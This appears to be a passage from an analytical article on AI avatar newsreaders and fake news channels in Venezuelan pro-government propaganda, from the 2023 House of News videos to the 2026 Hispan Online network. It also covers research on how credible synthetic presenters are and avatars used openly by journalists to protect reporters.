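Nobody seems to have measured what viewers of the House of News videos came to believe. No published survey asked Venezuelans whether they had seen the clips or whether they thought better of the economy afterwards. The view counts are not good evidence either, because paid advertising inflated them and some of the later views probably came from people who had read about the fake newsreaders and wanted to see one.

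### Reach and influence

In May 2023 Nisos judged that the channel "did not generate significant influence". It mentioned the channel's short life but gave no measurement. Still, Nisos sells investigations into influence operations, so it had little to gain from understating this one's effect. The judgement is also plausible because most of the videos were about the economy, and Venezuelans already knew from experience what food cost. The Guaidó video had a better chance of persuading people, because hardly anyone could check firsthand how the interim government had spent $150 million.

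The evidence from viewers is anecdotal. In *AI avatars can spread misinformation but also truth*, a columnist recalls talking to a few Venezuelans who thought the avatars were real journalists, and concluding that the propaganda was working. The avatars evidently fooled some people, but a viewer could believe that Noah was a real journalist and still think he was wrong about Venezuela.

AFP wrote that using bots to spread a message works "more often than not", but its only support was a saying about lies repeated 1,000 times, attributed to the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. House of News made five videos, so any repetition had to come from the accounts and broadcasters that picked them up. González told VICE that Venezuela's propaganda ecosystem "feeds on any type of content that could be useful". If so, it would have been hard, even with a good survey, to separate the effect of these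 clips from that of the other propaganda about the recovery.

González was more worried about what would come next. He told Caracas Chronicles in 2023 that propagandists would use AI at every stage of an influence operation, including working out which message would sway each small group of voters. He imagined, for example, someone asking an AI for 200,000 different tweets in praise of importing spaghetti trees and giving them to a network of bots. Nisos also thought the channel might inspire imitators.

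How well the videos worked also depends on whom they were for. If they were partly aimed abroad, as María Virginia Marín of ProBox thought, they probably failed there. But pretending to have a foreign audience was useful at home. When the VTV presenter said people in the United States were discussing the baseball takings, his viewers only had to believe him for the claim to work. González's view that the videos were for Venezuelans is more convincing, although the item on El Salvador would have suited viewers elsewhere in Latin America. Nobody has tested his claim that Venezuelans wouldn't notice the broken English, but it is reasonable, because many of them would have been reading the subtitles.

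### Experiments with artificial presenters

*De lo real a lo ficticio* (Osorio-Andrade, Arango-Espinal and Arango-Pastrana, 2024) tested whether people trust artificial presenters in general. In the experiment, 150 university students watched a Spanish-language news video about a new medical invention. Each student saw one of three presenters: a human, a highly realistic avatar or an avatar that looked fictional. The students found the news less credible from the realistic avatar than from the human. The fictional-looking avatar did not differ significantly from the human, though with about 50 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The researchers suggest that very realistic avatars put some people off. Noah and the other House of News presenters were also highly realistic avatars.

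*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments from 2023, the year of the House of News videos. In one, 365 American adults watched a lecture of about seven and a half minutes on viruses. Some saw the original recording of an actor, and others saw a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. On a scale from one to seven, viewers rated the credibility of the original 6.18 on average, and that of the version with both a synthetic face and voice 5.64. Replacing only the face or only the voice made no statistically significant difference. Viewers learned about as much from every version.

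Some 54 per cent of those who saw the fully synthetic version thought someone had digitally altered the video, but so did 14 per cent of those who saw the untouched recording. People who suspected alteration, rightly or wrongly, tended to find the video less credible.

Noah's lips were slightly out of sync with his speech, and another of the experiments tested a similar fault. The researchers delayed the sound of the real recording by a second, which is probably a worse fault than Noah's. Viewers found the presenter less vivid than in the original, and 41 per cent suspected alteration, against 10 per cent for the original, but credibility was not significantly lower. A Venezuelan who knew no English could have noticed that Noah's lips were out of sync, but it might not have made them doubt what he said.

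Together, the experiments suggest that an artificial presenter makes a message somewhat less credible, though perhaps not by much. A score of 5.64 out of seven is still high. But the lecture was accurate and politically neutral, and viewers had no reason to argue with it. Wegmann and colleagues warn that the effects could differ for news or partisan material, and in countries with other viewing habits, such as watching dubbed video. They also used different software from Synthesia's.

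Both studies compared an artificial presenter with a human one in otherwise similar videos. Neither tested what House of News tried to do, which was to make praise for the government look like a foreign journalist's opinion. It would be more useful here to compare Noah with a VTV presenter making the same claims. Many Venezuelans distrusted their own media, so an imitation foreigner might have persuaded them better than a familiar government supporter, even if he was less credible than a real foreign journalist. An experiment could test this by showing Venezuelans the same script read by different presenters, with and without an introduction by a VTV host.

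### Avatars under their own names

Maduro openly adopted AI presenters within weeks of joking that he was a robot. On his television programme *Con Maduro+* he introduced an avatar called "Sira", which then appeared on the programme often. The pro-government site Venezuela News introduced two more, "Venezia" and "Simón". According to Caracas Chronicles, all three narrated false reports about a Venezuela without a crisis.

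Sira's audience knew that she was artificial and whose programme she was on. She could make the government look modern, but she couldn't pass for an independent witness, as Noah was meant to. It is less clear what Venezuela News told its audience about Venezia and Simón. Caracas Chronicles' *A Month After the Disaster, Chavismo Tries to Control the Narrative* reports that the site closed unexpectedly in 2026 after the downfall of Alex Saab, the businessman whom an earlier network of fake sites had supported.

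The government's critics used avatars too. In 2023, ProBox used one called Boti to introduce a report on disinformation. A more serious use followed the presidential election of 28 July 2024, after which the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing the full vote tallies. Protests broke out, and the government arrested demonstrators and journalists. Reporters Without Borders counted at least 10 journalists arrested between mid-June and early September, eight of whom were still in prison on charges that included terrorism (Reuters, *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown*, 2024).

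Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, responded with "Operation Retweet", in which two avatars, "El Pana" ("the friend") and "La Chama" ("the girl"), read news from about a dozen independent Venezuelan outlets. Connectas's director, Carlos Huertas, told Reuters that it wanted AI to be the "face" of the news because reporters in the country were running much greater risks. In remarks published by the Texas television station KVIA, he compared Venezuelan journalists to firefighters, who have to attend a fire despite the danger, and said the avatars were there to protect them, not to replace them. The police couldn't arrest an avatar, but the protection was partial because people still had to gather the news.

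Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* quotes the avatars' first video: "We were generated by artificial intelligence, but our content is real". They added that journalists had written and verified the content and were using AI for security. The partners included ProBox and the outlets Efecto Cocuyo, Tal Cual, El Pitazo and Runrunes.

The people behind both El Pana and Noah stayed out of sight. But El Pana's viewers knew that he was artificial, why, and which organisations were responsible, and only the individual reporters remained anonymous. Noah's viewers were misled about what he was and had no accurate information about who had written his script.

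Admitting to using AI might have reduced trust in Operation Retweet. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), 40 people read news with no mention of AI, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but both kinds made readers more likely to check the sources. El Pana's explanation was longer than one line, so it may have lowered some viewers' trust. It may also have led viewers to check the sources, which would have helped Operation Retweet because its sources were real. But a small study of written news can't settle how people respond to a talking avatar, and it didn't test an explanation as sympathetic as protecting reporters from arrest.

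### Hispan Online

In 2026 a far larger network of YouTube channels posed as news outlets, as House of News had. Cazadores de Fake News named it "Hispan Online", after its busiest channel. They claimed to be from several countries, with names such as Colombia Actual, Informe Mexicano and Chile en Datos, and their newscasts praised acting president Delcy Rodríguez. The channels began to appear on 18 February, about six weeks after Maduro's capture.

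LatAm Journalism Review's *Coordinated YouTube campaign aims to legitimize image of Venezuela's Delcy Rodríguez* reported an early count of 14 channels and 32 million views. Cazadores de Fake News then searched Google's public record of advertisers for F. G. Medios, the Buenos Aires agency that had paid for the advertisements, and raised the total to 30 channels, at least 90 videos and more than 47.5 million views.

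That is more views than Venezuela has people, so unless many came from abroad, the same people must have seen the advertisements repeatedly. Many of the videos were also unlisted, so YouTube's search wouldn't normally have shown them, and advertising must account for most of their views. The total is a good guide to how much somebody was prepared to spend, but it is no better a measure of persuasion than the much smaller totals for House of News.

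The newsreaders were more than 20 human actors living in Argentina, hired by an intermediary agency. They came from Argentina, Colombia and Chile, and several had worked in voice-over and dubbing, which helped them imitate the accent of the country each newscast was supposedly from.

At least one, the journalist and actress Camila Arena, says she didn't know what she was working on. In a statement of 25 March, Arena (2026) wrote that a company had hired her as a freelancer, mainly for corporate videos. It gave her fragments of sentences to read in different accents for what it called a programme pilot. She says someone then edited the footage without her consent to make her look like a foreign correspondent who supported the Venezuelan government. She has an interest in distancing herself from the videos, but asking her to read disconnected phrases in several accents would fit an employer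 who was hiding the purpose of the job. Her position resembles that of Dan Dewhirst, the British actor whose avatar appeared in the House of News videos.

The network also had 30 websites, all registered between 17 and 25 February, which published 11,391 articles in a month. Venezuela was the country they covered most, in about 17 per cent of articles. Cazadores de Fake News suspect that AI or some other automation produced the articles, and the best reason to think so is the volume, about 380 a day. The sites also adapted the same stories for different countries. An article on joint ventures between Venezuela's state oil company and American firms appeared with identical figures on Dominican, Mexican and Brazilian sites. The Dominican version added Caribbean fuel prices, and the Brazilian one left a Spanish word untranslated.

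The suspicion is probably right. Ordinary translation software could explain the untranslated word, but rewriting stories for local readers at this rate would have taken a large staff. González predicted something close to this in 2023. Such articles can be convincing. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that participants trusted fake news equally whether AI or humans wrote it. But these sites had attracted little traffic by late March.

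### The Argentine firm and later findings

The registrations of at least five of the websites revealed their supposed owner as an Argentine political communications firm, listed as QSN Big Data for three sites and QSocial for two. The two QSocial sites were registered in the same second. According to Cazadores de Fake News, the Argentine newspaper La Nación separately reported that the firm had recruited the actors through a casting process and filmed the videos at its Buenos Aires offices. After the 2024 election, the firm also published a poll that backed the Venezuelan supreme court's decision to declare Maduro the winner.

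The firm's director, Martín Buzzi, a former governor of the province of Chubut, denied involvement to La Nación. The firm had not answered Cazadores de Fake News by 24 March. The registrations alone would not disprove his denial, because anyone registering a website can enter another company's name, and the fact-checkers could not rule this out. Together with La Nación's sources, the registrations make a stronger case than Nisos had against its suspect in 2023, which relied mostly on one matching script. Neither the registrations nor the newspaper's reporting establishes who ordered or paid for the campaign.

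Google has since removed YouTube channels that could be related. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed 40 channels in March that were linked to Venezuela and supported its government. According to Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), it removed another 43 such channels in April and 28 pro-government channels in June. Google did not name any of the channels, and the trail from Hispan Online led to Argentina.

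In April Google also removed 13 channels linked to Argentina that backed a candidate in Colombia's presidential election. The fact-checkers had wondered whether Hispan Online's material about other countries was camouflage or served other campaigns, but no public evidence connects those 13 channels to the network. Deceptive channels also targeted the Venezuelan government. In March Google removed 32 channels linked to Colombia that criticised it.

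Another campaign began in August 2026. Caracas Chronicles' *The Digital Operation Defending a Venezuelan Oligarch* (2026) describes at least 75 fake accounts on X that defended the oil businessman Alejandro Betancourt, praised Rodríguez's administration and attacked the opposition leader María Corina Machado. The accounts' activity led the fact-checkers to 13 new websites. These sites recall Hispan Online, but such campaigns often use new websites, which are cheap to set up, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared operator.

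### Why actors replaced avatars

By 2026 avatars were better than Noah, but Hispan Online still paid people to read the news. Its operators apparently had no objection to AI, since they probably used it for the articles. If avatars had been essential to House of News, an operation with this much money would probably have used them too.

One operator's choice of actors over avatars doesn't show that avatars are ineffective, and it has several possible explanations. Actors could do regional accents, and a human face may be slightly more credible. Synthesia's stricter rules would have been an obstacle to using avatars, though other companies' tools were available. Fact-checkers can also match a stock avatar to a catalogue, as they did in 2023, but they identified the actors too, and an actor can tell journalists about the job. Or the firm that made the videos may have been used to working with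 a studio and a cast.

The AI-generated avatars seem to have been replaceable. House of News and Hispan Online both relied on invented news outlets, flattering reports about Venezuela and paid advertising on YouTube. The avatars' main advantage was probably their price, since they let someone imitate a foreign newsroom for about $30 a month. They also attracted foreign press coverage to a channel with five videos.
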